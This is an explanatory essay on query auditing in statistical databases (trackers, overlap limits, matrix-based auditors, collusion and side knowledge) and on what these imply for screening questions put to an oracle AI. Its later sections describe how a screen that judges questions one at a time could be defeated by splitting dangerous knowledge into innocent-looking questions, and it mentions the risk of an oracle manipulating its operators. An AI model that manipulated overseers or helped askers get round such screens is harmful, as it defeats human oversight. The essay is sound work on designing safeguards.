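# Query auditing in statistical databases and what it implies for screening questions to an oracle AI

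## What is query auditing, and what does it have to do with an oracle AI?

Query auditing is a method of protecting confidential records in a database that answers questions about groups of people. A program logs every question and answer, and checks each new question against the log. If the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would let somebody work out a protected fact about one person, the program refuses to give it. Computer scientists worked on the method from the 1970s on, mostly with census data, hospital files and payrolls in mind, and proved results about when it works and what its drawbacks are. Some of that work may apply to the newer problem of deciding which questions an oracle AI may answer. An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions.

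### Two totals and one salary

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), imagine an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. The department keeps individual salaries secret but gives out totals for groups. With invented figures, two of those totals might look like this:

| Question | Professors in the group | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total salary of all professors | 5 | $610,000 |
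| Total salary of male professors | 4 | $482,000 |

Neither line gives anybody's pay. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $128,000, which is what the female professor earns.

The department's payroll is a statistical database, a collection of records about individuals that is used to answer questions, or queries, about groups, such as sums, counts and maxima. Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), splits a query into a formula that selects records by their attributes (sex, department, rank) and a statistic computed over the selected records, which she calls the query set. The two query sets in the table differ by one record, so the difference between the two answers is that person's pay. Averages reveal the same figure to anyone who knows the group sizes, since 5 × $122,000 minus 4 × $120,500 is also $128,000.

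A database is compromised when a user can deduce a protected value, as has happened with the female professor's salary. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, gave an exact definition. If the secret values are d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, a series of queries compromises the database when there is some person i for whom every database that would have produced the same answers has the same value dᵢ. Many sets of four salaries add up to $482,000, so the totals don't determine any of the men's salaries. But the woman earns $128,000 in every payroll that fits both totals, which is a full compromise of her record.

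Their definition also allows for a user who knows some of the values before asking anything. This side knowledge makes small groups risky. In a group of two, either member can ask for the total and subtract his own pay to find the other's. Denning and Schlorer note that a database may therefore treat statistics on groups of two as sensitive, as well as groups of one.

Answers can also leak a protected value without revealing it exactly, by making it much more certain than it was. This is called partial compromise. Denning and Schlorer describe a rule that the US Census Bureau used against it for economic data. Under the rule, a total is sensitive if n or fewer respondents make up more than k per cent of it, and n and k usually stay secret. If one mill makes 95 per cent of a county's steel, the county's total is a good estimate of that mill's output. Even a count of zero reveals something,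 because it shows that nobody in the database has the combination of attributes in the query.

Subtracting one total from another is the easiest leak to spot. Dobkin and colleagues constructed a less obvious one from nine imaginary donors to political parties. Their database gives only the combined gift of all donors who share an attribute, whether industry, political leaning, region or the degree of favour that the administration shows them. There are twelve such totals, each covers exactly three donors, and no two of them differ by a single person. They still fix all nine gifts. For the first donor, a Democrat in steel from the Northeast whom the administration favours highly, the following combination works (in thousands of dollars):

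9 × gift = steel + Democrats + 4 × high favour + 3 × Northeast + 2 × low favour − Republicans − 4 × sugar − 3 × South

= 270 + 186 + 2,040 + 270 + 348 − 564 − 480 − 1,530 = 540

Each of the other eight donors either cancels out or never appears, so the first donor gave $60,000. A clerk reading the twelve totals would be unlikely to notice this.

### Ways of preventing the deduction

An inference control is any method meant to stop users from deducing protected facts from permitted answers. Denning and Schlorer sort these methods into two families. Some restrict which queries the database will answer, and others add noise, which is deliberate random error in the data or the answers. They divide the restrictions by what the system consults before deciding. A memoryless control looks only at the new query. It might refuse queries about very small groups, though a rule that every group must have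 at least four members would allow both lines of the salary table. An a priori control fixes in advance which statistics may be released. The department might decide to publish the total for all professors but never the total for men. An audit-based control records the statistics already released and checks whether a user could combine the new one with them to deduce a protected fact.

Query auditing is the audit-based kind. The program that makes the check is called the auditor, and its "no answer" response is called a refusal, or a denial in the database papers.

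Denning and Schlorer judge every control by its security, cost, and information loss. Information loss includes both noise and harmless statistics withheld unnecessarily. It matters because a database could achieve perfect security by refusing every query, but nobody would build such a database.

### Census offices, hospitals and payrolls

Census offices faced the problem first, and for a long time they handled it before publication. Denning reports that they removed social security numbers and exact locations and released statistics from only a small sample of the population. The 1960 US census, for example, was released on tape as a random sample of one record in a thousand, so a snooper had at best a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a given record to the right person. Such methods suit an office that has a very large body of records and decides only once what to release.

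They work much less well for an on-line database, where users compose their own queries, the records change from week to week, and a fixed sample of a few thousand patients is too small for useful statistics. Denning and Schlorer give the example of a hospital, where doctors need a patient's full record, administrators may see only summaries, and both use the same system. They trace computer scientists' interest in the problem to Hoffman and Miller's 1970 article "Getting a personal dossier from a statistical data bank". As far as they know, Ivan Fellegi was the first to suggest keeping an audit trail, though he proposed no practical way of doing it.

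Existing computer protections were of little help. An operating system can break a complicated operation into accesses to separate files and decide on each one independently. Dobkin and colleagues point out that a database has to decide on the whole query at once, and that the decision depends on the query history, meaning what the user has already learned. Denying an administrator the right to open the salary file does not prevent what the table above shows, since she never opens the file.

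Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, say that users should get only statistical information, and that no sequence of queries should be enough to infer protected information about any individual. According to Denning and Schlorer, most studies up to the late 1970s concluded that every conceivable control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or intractable to implement. By 1983 they were more hopeful, but they were hoping for controls that hold the risk to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost, which is a weaker aim than Chin and Ozsoyoglu's.

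### Checking afterwards and checking beforehand

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, distinguishes offline from online auditing. Offline auditing checks a finished collection of queries and answers to see whether they revealed anything forbidden, so it detects a leak after it has happened. Online auditing is meant to prevent leaks by taking queries one at a time and checking each before answering it.

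Suppose an analyst asks the payroll database for the total salary of all professors. The log of past queries is empty and the total doesn't reveal any one professor's salary, so an online auditor allows the query. She then asks for the total for men. The auditor refuses, because she could subtract that total from the first to get the salary of the only female professor. If she had asked in the opposite order, she would have received the men's total and been refused the total for everyone. The statistics an analyst can get therefore depend on which she asks for first, even though the auditor is protecting the same salary in both cases.

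An offline auditor running over the same log at the end of the week would find both totals released and report a compromise. The department could then close the analyst's account, but she would already know the number. Offline auditing is still useful for holding people to account. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, study how to decide whether a batch of queries that the system has already answered is suspicious, given a part of the database that should have stayed confidential. They consider several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how much they guarantee to detect and in how hard the check is to compute.

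Running an offline auditor before every release, with the new answer included, may not be enough to make it a safe online auditor. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* notes that a refusal itself releases information and can disclose data.

### Oracle AI

The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), is the fullest early treatment. They worry that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Limiting such a system to answering questions takes away its other means of acting, but they find that even this approach presents considerable challenges. They discuss physical confinement, the risk that the oracle manipulates the people who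 talk to it, and the choice of what to ask.

On that choice they put forward several restrictions:

- Askers keep their questions narrow.
- The operators publish the list of questions in advance.
- A question goes to the oracle only if a supermajority votes for it, that is, a larger share than a bare majority.
- The question carries a clause telling the oracle not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive.
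- The oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

Each of these is a question screen, meaning all or part of any rule, program or procedure that decides which questions an oracle AI may answer. The restrictions apply at different stages. The narrowness rule applies while the asker is still writing the question. Publication lets outsiders object before the oracle answers, and a vote takes the decision away from any single asker, who might want the answer for private ends. The disruption clause applies last and leaves the judgement to the oracle, the only party that can see the answer at that point. Allowing only three replies gives the oracle very little room to persuade or mislead at length, but it also rules out any question whose useful answer is a design, an explanation or a number.

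Most of these resemble controls in the database literature, although the comparison is an inference. A list fixed in advance resembles an a priori control and has the same appeal, because somebody can examine all the questions together before the oracle answers any. Narrowness and the three permitted replies resemble memoryless controls, since a person can apply them without knowing the oracle's earlier answers. The vote may or may not be memoryless, depending on whether the voters have those answers in front of them. The clause produces refusals that depend on the content of the answer, which raises the question of what an asker can learn from them. None of the five, as it stands, requires a log.

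The idea of a powerful system that answers without acting is still current. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own.

What would a log be for? Suppose that some dangerous procedure has two stages, and that each stage also has ordinary industrial uses. A screen that looks at one question at a time may pass a question about the first stage on Monday and a question about the second on Thursday, with good reason both times. By Friday the asker is in the position of the analyst with two salary totals. If the resemblance holds generally, the parts correspond as follows:

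| Statistical database | Oracle AI |
|---|---|
| Secret record, such as one person's salary | Dangerous knowledge, such as a complete harmful procedure |
| Analyst | Asker |
| Query | Question |
| Auditor | Question screen |
| Log of earlier queries and answers | Log of earlier questions and answers |
| Compromise: the analyst can deduce the record | The asker can assemble the dangerous knowledge |

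The table states a hypothesis. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton could give an exact definition of compromise because their secrets were numbers in a known list and every answer was a mathematical function of those numbers, such as a sum or a median. Most questions people would want to ask an oracle do not have that form. A theorem about databases applies to a question screen only where its assumptions also hold for the oracle, so each theorem's assumptions need to be tested separately.

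## Why is it not enough to check each question on its own?

Memoryless controls, which check only the new query, use few resources because the system doesn't have to store a query history. Designers of statistical databases tried several of them, and for each one researchers found a series of permitted queries that revealed a forbidden answer.

### A minimum group size

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, use an imaginary college with twelve employees:

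| Name | Sex | Department | Post | Salary ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
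| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

Users never see this table. They get only counts and salary totals for groups, which they can define with "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science. He asks how many such professors there are, and the answer is one. He then asks how many of them earn $15,000, and the answer is again one. He now knows Dodd's salary, although he never asked for a salary total.

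The subtraction that exposed the engineering professor's pay still works if the operators choose a minimum, k, and refuse every query about fewer than k records. The total for all twelve employees is $194,000, and the total for everyone except female professors of computer science is $179,000. The difference is Dodd's pay, $15,000.

Operators therefore also refuse queries about more than n − k records, where n is the number of records in the database. In the college, they would answer only queries about two to ten people. Denning and Schlorer explain this upper limit with the idea that each query has an "implied query set", the records it leaves out. A question about eleven of the twelve employees is in effect also a question about the twelfth.

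Using both limits still doesn't stop someone from learning about one person by comparing two medium-sized groups. Wu (2021), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, describes an employer who can get statistics from the company's health insurer. The employer asks how many of the staff who joined before a certain date have a stigmatizing medical condition, then asks the same about those who joined before the following day. If the answers are 417 and 418, and only one person joined on that date, the employer has learned that this person has the condition. In a large company, neither group is near either limit.

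### Trackers

Schlorer found a systematic way to do this when the user already knows enough about someone to single them out. The user splits the description into two parts, A and B, and asks about everyone who fits A, then about everyone who fits A but not B. The second description is called an individual tracker. For Dodd, A could be "female" and B "professor of computer science". The college has five women, and four of them are not professors of computer science, so only one person fits both parts. The five women's salaries total $90,000 and the other four's total $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

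An individual tracker works for only one person, so each new target needs a new tracker. Denning and colleagues removed that limitation with the general tracker, which is any description T that fits at least 2k and at most n − 2k of the records. In the college, with k = 2, T has to fit four to eight people. "Male" fits seven, so it qualifies.

Let C be the group that the database refuses to discuss because it has fewer than k members. The user asks about two larger groups, "C or T" and "C or not T". Everybody in the database is either in T or outside it, so the two groups together cover everybody once. They also cover each member of C a second time: a member of C who is in T belongs to the second group as well, and one who is outside T belongs to the first group as well. Adding the two answers and subtracting the total for the whole database therefore leaves the answer for C:

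answer(C) = answer(C or T) + answer(C or not T) − answer(everybody)

The database may refuse the query about everybody because that group is above the upper limit, but the user can get the same figure by adding the answers for T and "not T", which are both permitted. The padded groups are permitted too. Each contains at least 2k records, because T and "not T" do, and fewer than n − k, because C adds fewer than k records to at most n − 2k.

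Here is the calculation for Dodd, with "male" as the tracker:

| Query | People | Total salary ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 104 |
| Women | 5 | 90 |
| Female professors of computer science, or men | 8 | 119 |
| Female professors of computer science, or women | 5 | 90 |

The count is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, so Dodd is the only person in the group. Her salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, or $15,000. Since she is a woman, the whole amount is the difference between the men's total with her added and the men's total alone. The formula works even if the user doesn't know which side of the tracker his target is on, or if a forbidden group has members on both sides. The same tracker works for every forbidden group in the database.

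Raising k doesn't help much. A general tracker can't exist once k is more than a quarter of n, but Denning and colleagues get around this limit with a "double tracker", a pair of groups in which one contains the other. With k = 4, the college would answer queries only about groups of four to eight people. The four mathematicians, who are all professors, and the eight professors still form a double tracker. The user adds the total salary of the professors (158) to that of the mathematicians and Dodd (98). He then subtracts the total for the mathematicians (83) and the total for the professors who are not both mathematicians and female professors of computer science. Nobody is both, so that last total is also 158, and the result is Dodd's salary, 15.

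Double trackers no longer exist once k exceeds a third of n. Individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to half of n, but by then the database answers only queries about roughly half of its records, which makes it useless as a source of statistics.

### How easy a tracker is to find

Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Most useful databases easily meet that condition. In a medical database, Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Somebody who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker, if one existed, within 1,024 (2¹⁰) queries. Schlorer also calculated that, if every value of an attribute is equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups would work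 as general trackers, so a user could find one by guessing.

Real attributes are not equally common, and Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of the search for trackers in real databases. They still conclude that trackers are easy to find and use. The variety among people that makes a database interesting to a statistician also makes it more likely to have a tracker.

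### Limiting the overlap between queries

Trackers depend on groups that share nearly all their members. For example, the group of men and the group of men plus Dodd have seven people in common. An obvious defense is to refuse any query that shares more than a few records with an earlier one. Denning and Schlorer class this rule as audit-based because it requires a log of earlier queries. But the rule only compares the membership of two groups at a time, and doesn't check what someone could deduce by combining the answers.

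Dobkin and colleagues studied how many queries a user needs to deduce one more value under the rule for totals. Every query covers exactly k records, any two queries may share at most r records, and the user already knows ℓ of the values.

Their method is easiest to follow with groups of four, where any two groups share one person. Suppose Ann earns $100,000 and wants to know what Bob earns. She arranges nine colleagues in a three-by-three square and asks for six salary totals, one for each row plus herself and one for each column plus Bob. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

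| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Answer: row plus Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 280 |
| Row 2 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 310 |
| Row 3 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 295 |
| Answer: column plus Bob | 230 | 290 | 320 | |

Ann sees only the six answers. Any two of her groups share one person, who is Ann for two rows, Bob for two columns, and a colleague for a row and a column. The row answers add up to $885,000 and the column answers to $840,000. Each colleague appears once in each sum and cancels out, so the difference of $45,000 is three times Ann's salary minus three times Bob's. Bob earns $15,000 less than Ann, so his salary is $85,000.

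For groups of 100, the square has 99 rows and 99 columns. Ann needs 198 queries, and the database must contain 9,801 colleagues besides Ann and Bob. More generally, (2k − (ℓ + 1))/r queries are enough, provided the numbers divide suitably and the database is large enough. With k = 100 and ℓ = 1, that gives 198 queries if groups may share one record and 66 if they may share three.

Dobkin and colleagues also prove a minimum. Every colleague whose salary Ann doesn't know has to appear in at least two queries, or it can't cancel. Her first query brings in at least 98 such colleagues, and each later query can repeat only one of them, so she needs at least 99 queries in all. A limit on overlap combined with a limit on the number of queries therefore does protect the data, and they say so. An operator could cut each user off after 98 queries, though two users who pooled their answers would have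 196 between them. Small databases are safe without any such cut-off. With these settings, no series of queries can compromise a database of fewer than 5,049 records. (Between 5,049 and 9,803, these two results leave the question open.)

The rule allows very few queries when the groups are large, as they are in most statistical work. Suppose that every query must cover at least a tenth of a database of 10,000 people, and that no two queries may share more than one person. Eleven groups of 1,000 would form 55 pairs, each sharing at most one person, so they would need at least 11,000 − 55 = 10,945 different people. The database can therefore answer at most ten such queries and must refuse any more. A database of a million people would also stop at ten. If every group is a fixed fraction of the data, the limit on the number of queries doesn't grow with the database.

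The rule is safe in that case, because with groups of exactly 1,000, a compromise would require a database of about half a million records. But it would stop the college from publishing the total salary of all staff and then the totals for men and for women, which Denning and Schlorer give as an ordinary request. They conclude that overlap control loses so much information that it has "no practical interest".

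Changing the statistic doesn't remove the problem either. Dobkin and colleagues also consider a database that releases only medians, without identifying whose value each one is. They allow groups of a fixed odd size to overlap freely and assume all the values are different. When each group has 99 people, 152 medians are enough to determine one person's value exactly, and this works with as few as 101 records in the database.

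### What the answers imply together

In the 198-query attack, no set of 98 answers determines a salary that Ann didn't already know. An inspector who checked the queries singly, in pairs or in batches of fifty would therefore find nothing wrong. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* describes the threat as "carefully designed sequences of statistical queries" whose answers the questioner correlates.

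A rule that ignores past queries always gives the same result for the same query, so a patient user can eventually collect every answer it permits. Such a rule protects a secret only if all the permitted answers together don't reveal it. Limits on group size don't meet that condition, because the padded groups are all permitted and the forbidden total can be calculated from their totals.

Some rules do meet it. Under partitioning, the operators divide the records into fixed blocks and answer only queries about whole blocks or combinations of them. If the college's blocks were its three departments, a user could never learn more about the three statisticians' salaries than their total, however he combined the answers. But he also couldn't get the total for women or for professors, because those groups cut across departments. The protection also works only if the records stay the same. If a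 fourth statistician joined between two queries for the department's total, the difference between the answers would be her salary.

Other rules accept some risk. Denning and Schlorer describe one that refuses a query unless the number of records exceeds a set multiple of the number of possible combinations of values for the query's attributes. In data from 27 databases, a multiple of 17 corresponded to an identification risk of about one per cent. That may be good enough for many purposes, particularly with noise added, but they say that no rule of this type guarantees that the permitted tables are safe.

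The examples so far use arithmetic, but permitted queries can reveal a secret without it. *A Data Level Database Inference Detection System* (Yip, 1998) describes a database with employees' names and job titles in one table and job titles and salaries in another. Any user may look up an employee's job title or the salary for a job title, but ordinary users may not see a named employee's salary. If each job title has only one salary, a user can work out an employee's salary from two permitted look-ups. Making the salaries of job titles confidential would stop this, but it would also block users who only want to know what a job pays. Yip's system instead keeps a history of each user's queries.

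### Judging an oracle's questions one at a time

None of these papers is about oracle AIs, so applying them to one is an inference. Trackers and the 198-query attack apply to an oracle only when people ask it for exact counts or totals about a fixed group of people.

The argument about rules that ignore the history carries over because it doesn't depend on arithmetic. If a screen ignores earlier answers, an asker can collect every answer it would ever allow, so the screen is safe only if all those answers are harmless together. Restricting the form of the reply doesn't ensure this. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one item in a list of a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, even though each reply obeys the rule that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest.

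A human judge would do better than a rule about form, and would probably notice twenty questions closing in on something forbidden if they came one after another. But even a careful judge would miss the problem in Yip's example. "What is this person's job?" and "What does this job pay?" are both reasonable questions, and the harm comes only from having both answers. Voting on each question separately has the same weakness, however large the majority. Publishing the list of questions in advance avoids this weakness only if the reviewers judge the list as a whole.

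It is less clear how often an asker could exploit this. A general tracker works on any target without prior knowledge of it, but none of the work on databases offers a comparable method for splitting an arbitrary piece of dangerous knowledge into innocent questions. An asker who doesn't already understand a procedure may not know which pieces to ask for. That makes the attack harder for novices than for people who are missing only one or two steps, and a screen that keeps no record of earlier questions can't distinguish the two.

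## What must a screener remember to catch harmful combinations?

A screener needs a record of earlier answers and a way to calculate what they imply together to catch a harmful combination. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's auditor, Audit Expert, does both for totals. It logs the totals as a system of linear equations in which the protected values are the unknowns.

### The matrix test

Suppose three employees have secret salaries, and a database will give the total of any two. A user asks for the total of the first and second salaries and gets 110 (all figures are invented and in thousands of dollars). He then gets 130 for the second and third. He still doesn't know any one salary, because the three could be 50, 60 and 70, or 40, 70 and 60, or many other combinations. But if the database also tells him that the first and third salaries total 120, he can work out all three. The three answers add up to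 360 and include each salary twice, so the salaries total 180. Subtracting each answer in turn from 180 gives 70, 50 and 60 for the third, first and second employees.

Any two of these answers are safe, but all three together determine all three values. To detect this, the auditor writes each query as a row of a matrix, with one column per employee. The entry is 1 if the query includes that employee and 0 if it doesn't.

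| Query | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First and third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user can multiply answers by any number and add or subtract them, which combines the corresponding rows in the same way. If some combination of rows has only one non-zero entry, the same combination of answers reveals the salary of the employee that entry represents. If no combination does, then for every employee, at least two payrolls fit all the answers but differ on that employee's pay. The test therefore finds every full compromise, provided that a salary could be any real number.

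The auditor can't try every combination, because there are infinitely many. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, explain that Audit Expert instead keeps a compact matrix that describes exactly what the user knows. Its columns stand for particular combinations of records, which keeps all its entries at 0 or 1. Ordinary row reduction, the usual way of solving simultaneous equations, makes the same check and is easier to follow. Each stored row has a lead column, where its own entry is 1 and every other stored row has a 0. For each new query, the auditor does the following:

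1. It writes the query as a row of zeros and ones.
2. It subtracts multiples of the stored rows until the new row has a 0 in each of their lead columns.
3. If only zeros remain, the user could already have calculated the answer. The auditor releases it and stores nothing.
4. Otherwise it picks a column where the new row isn't zero, makes that the row's lead column, and divides the row so that the entry there is 1. It then subtracts multiples of the new row from the stored rows to clear that column.
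5. It looks for a row with only one non-zero entry. If it finds one, it refuses the query and restores the old matrix. Otherwise it answers and keeps the new matrix.

In the example, the auditor stores the rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1) after the first two queries. The third query is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the first stored row gives (0, 0, 2), and dividing by two gives (0, 0, 1). Answering the query would therefore reveal the third salary, so the auditor refuses.

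Step 5 only has to check the stored rows. In any combination of them, the entry in each lead column is the multiplier of that column's row. A combination with a single non-zero entry can therefore use only one stored row, and that row must already isolate somebody.

A safe matrix for n records never has more than n − 1 rows, since n independent equations would determine every salary. For each query, the auditor adjusts at most n − 1 rows of n entries, so the running time grows with n², as Adam and Wortmann also report. It doesn't grow with the number of past queries. Chin and Ozsoyoglu emphasize that the whole history fits in finite storage, however long it gets, but they recommend the method for small databases. A database of 10,000 records needs a matrix of up to 100 million entries, which an ordinary laptop can now hold. A million records would need up to a trillion.

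The check takes less computation if every query covers an unbroken run of records, such as employees 3 to 7 in order of seniority. The auditor can number the gaps between n records, with gap 0 before the first record and gap n after the last. The total for employees 3 to 7 then links gap 2 to gap 7. If a chain of links connects gap 4 to gap 5, the user can calculate employee 5's salary by adding and subtracting the totals along the chain. The auditor needs to remember only which gaps are connected. According to Adam and Wortmann, Chin and others reduced the time per range query to a multiple of n, as long as there had been fewer than n queries.

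### Leaks that the test permits

Audit Expert looks only for full compromise. After the first two answers in the example, the stored row (1, 0, −1) means that the user knows the third employee earns exactly 20 more than the first. The auditor permits this. It would also release a total of 102 for two people when everyone knows that the lowest salary is 50, although each of them must then earn between 50 and 52. (If the secrets can only be 0 or 1, such limits can fix a value exactly, and checking for that is much harder.)

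Other auditors track the range each value must lie in. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* reports that earlier versions used linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values that fit a set of constraints, and went back over all the past answers for every new query. The paper proposes storing the current bounds and updating them after each query, which saves time and storage.

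In another respect the matrix test is stricter than it has to be. Adam and Wortmann give an example with five records and four queries:

x₁ + x₂ = d₁
x₃ + x₄ = d₂
x₁ + x₃ + x₅ = d₃
x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = d₄

Subtracting the first two answers from the last two would leave 2x₅, so the auditor refuses the fourth query. But a snooper could use the four answers only if he knew exactly which people were in each group. Users describe groups by attributes such as age or department, and Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, think few users would know the membership well enough. The auditor can't tell which users do, so it refuses the query whoever asks.

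### What the log has to cover

An answer stays dangerous as long as somebody remembers it. If the operators cleared the log every January, a user could ask for two of the three totals in December and the third after the log was cleared. With row reduction, keeping the information permanently takes little storage, because the auditor can discard the original list of queries once their rows are in the matrix.

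The log also has to cover everyone who might pool answers. Adam and Wortmann describe auditing as keeping a log for each user. With separate logs, three people could each ask for one of the three totals. The auditor would answer all of them because each log would contain only one harmless row, and together the three would have the whole payroll. One person with three accounts could do the same. Adam and Wortmann doubt that auditing can work in practice, partly because they see no feasible way to account for collusion.

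A single log for all users stops collusion, but it treats them all as one asker, including people who would never share answers.

Side knowledge is harder to record because it comes from outside the system, so the operators have to find out what each user knows. If they learn that a user knows the first salary, they can add the row (1, 0, 0) to his log and ignore that row when they look for compromises. The auditor would then refuse him the total of the first and second salaries. Without the extra row, the first employee could get the first two totals, subtract his own 50 from 110 to find that the second earns 60, and subtract that from 130 to find that the third earns 70.

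The same weakness exists in a database of any size. Once an auditor has stored n − 1 rows, its answers still don't reveal any salary, but anyone who has all those answers and learns one salary from another source can calculate the rest.

Adam and Wortmann describe a more ambitious design by Chin and Ozsoyoglu. For each group of users, the system would record what they have learned from queries and what they know from elsewhere, and it would check this record before answering. As far as Adam and Wortmann knew in 1989, nobody had built the complete system.

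Finally, the log has to account for changes to the data. Totals from before and after someone joins reveal the newcomer's salary, as with the fourth statistician at the college. The matrix test will detect this if the auditor adds a column for the newcomer and leaves the earlier row unchanged. When someone leaves, the auditor has to keep that person's column, since earlier totals still include the salary. The matrix therefore needs a column for everyone who has ever been in the database.

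A pay rise causes a subtler problem because the old and new salaries are different unknowns, so the auditor needs a column for each. If it answers a query for the total before and after the third employee's rise, the difference is a row with two non-zero entries, −1 for the old salary and 1 for the new one. The test finds no compromise, although the user now knows the exact size of the rise. To protect that figure, the operator also has to test whether users can work out the difference between the two salaries. The operator could instead hold back changes until at least two affect the same group. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed this for databases divided into fixed blocks, but Adam and Wortmann object that users of a live database need up-to-date statistics.

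### Using up other people's questions

With a shared log, the first person to ask can determine what everyone else may learn. Suppose a user of the twelve-person college database idly asks for the total salary of everybody except Dodd. The auditor finds no compromise and answers 179. From then on it has to refuse the total for the whole college, which is the statistic most people want, because subtracting 179 would reveal Dodd's pay.

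The user may not intend any harm, and the auditor couldn't tell if he did. Giving each user a separate log would solve this problem but make collusion possible again. The operator has to accept one problem or the other unless he can rule out collusion some other way.

One partial remedy is to put the most useful statistics in the log before users can ask anything. The college could begin with the totals for men, for women and for each department. These totals don't determine anybody's salary, even though Flynn is the only woman in statistics. The total for the whole college follows from them, so the auditor will always release it and will refuse the query about everybody except Dodd.

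Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that choosing the statistics that give users the most information without compromising the database is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. An auditor that takes queries as they come instead accepts whatever is safe at the time, so the statistics users receive depend on the order in which the queries arrive.

Operators can also decide on all the permitted queries in advance. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* finds that this static use of Audit Expert needs much less storage and time than the original, dynamic use, so it suits large databases as well as small ones.

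A simple static rule divides the college's twelve employees into two teams of six, permits every query that includes equal numbers from both teams, and refuses the rest. If everyone on the first team earned $1,000 more and everyone on the second team $1,000 less, every permitted answer would be the same. No combination of answers can therefore determine a salary, whatever the order of the queries and even if the people asking them collude. The rule permits 923 of the 4,095 possible groups, and a theorem that Paul Erdős proved in 1945 implies that no rule can permit more without allowing a full compromise.

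But the 923 groups may not include the ones people want. The college could never release the total for either sex, because it has seven men and five women, and neither number splits evenly between the teams. The rule also fails completely against side knowledge. Someone who knew one person's salary could ask for the total of that person and each member of the other team in turn, and then work out everyone else's salary.

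### How often the auditor refuses

If useful queries usually conflicted with each other, an auditor would have to refuse most of them. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that a sum auditor remains useful in practice for large databases, where it refuses few queries.

The matrix test helps to explain why size matters. Suppose users choose groups at random, so that each of the n records is equally likely to be in or out of a query. The chance that the first t answers reveal anybody's value is then at most

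t × n / 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ

Suppose t answers isolate one person. Then at least one of the t query rows is a combination of the other t − 1 rows and the row for that person alone. Combinations of t rows include at most 2ᵗ rows made up entirely of zeros and ones, so a group chosen at random from the 2ⁿ possible groups is one of them with probability at most 2ᵗ/2ⁿ. Multiplying by the t queries and the n people gives the formula.

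| Records | Random queries | Chance of any refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | Less than 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 970 | Less than 0.1 per cent |

The number of queries the auditor can answer before its first refusal therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database. Overlap control does worse, because its limit doesn't grow when every group is a fixed fraction of the data.

The good results don't last, though. With 1,000 records, the matrix can hold at most 999 rows, and random queries add a new row almost every time. Once it is full, the auditor can answer only queries whose results follow from earlier ones. By Erdős's theorem, those queries cover at most about 2.5 per cent of all possible groups, so the auditor would refuse nearly every random query, and an analyst who arrives late may get few answers.

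Real queries are not random either. Analysts ask about overlapping groups with a few shared attributes, and sometimes about groups that differ by one person, so an auditor may have to refuse some queries early on. But analysts also repeat each other's queries, and a repeated query reveals nothing new. Few refusals on a large database are therefore good evidence that auditing can be useful, but little evidence of how it would work on a busy database whose log never expires.

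### Checking questions without seeing them

A complete log shows the operator what every user has asked. A drug company querying a hospital's database might not want the hospital to know which disease it is researching. In *Private Inference Control* (2004), David Woodruff and Jessica Staddon designed cryptographic protocols that let a user retrieve an item only if it doesn't complete a forbidden combination, and that keep the server from learning which item he retrieved.

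Later researchers extended the idea to sums and other statistics, using rules that depend on which records the queries cover, not on the results. The matrix test doesn't use the answers either. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent collusion, however, because two users can still pool what each was allowed to retrieve.

### A log for an oracle

Applying any of this to an oracle AI is an inference. The matrix test works only for totals, but the requirements for the log carry over because they depend on what askers can remember, share and learn elsewhere.

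With the two-stage procedure, a screen that kept a separate log for each asker would miss two people who each asked about a different stage. A screen with a shared log would catch them, but it would also have to refuse a brewery that asked about the second stage after a paint manufacturer had asked about the first. For an oracle with many users, this could block many harmless questions. Side knowledge is a bigger problem here than with salaries, because an asker might find one stage in a textbook and need the oracle only for the other.

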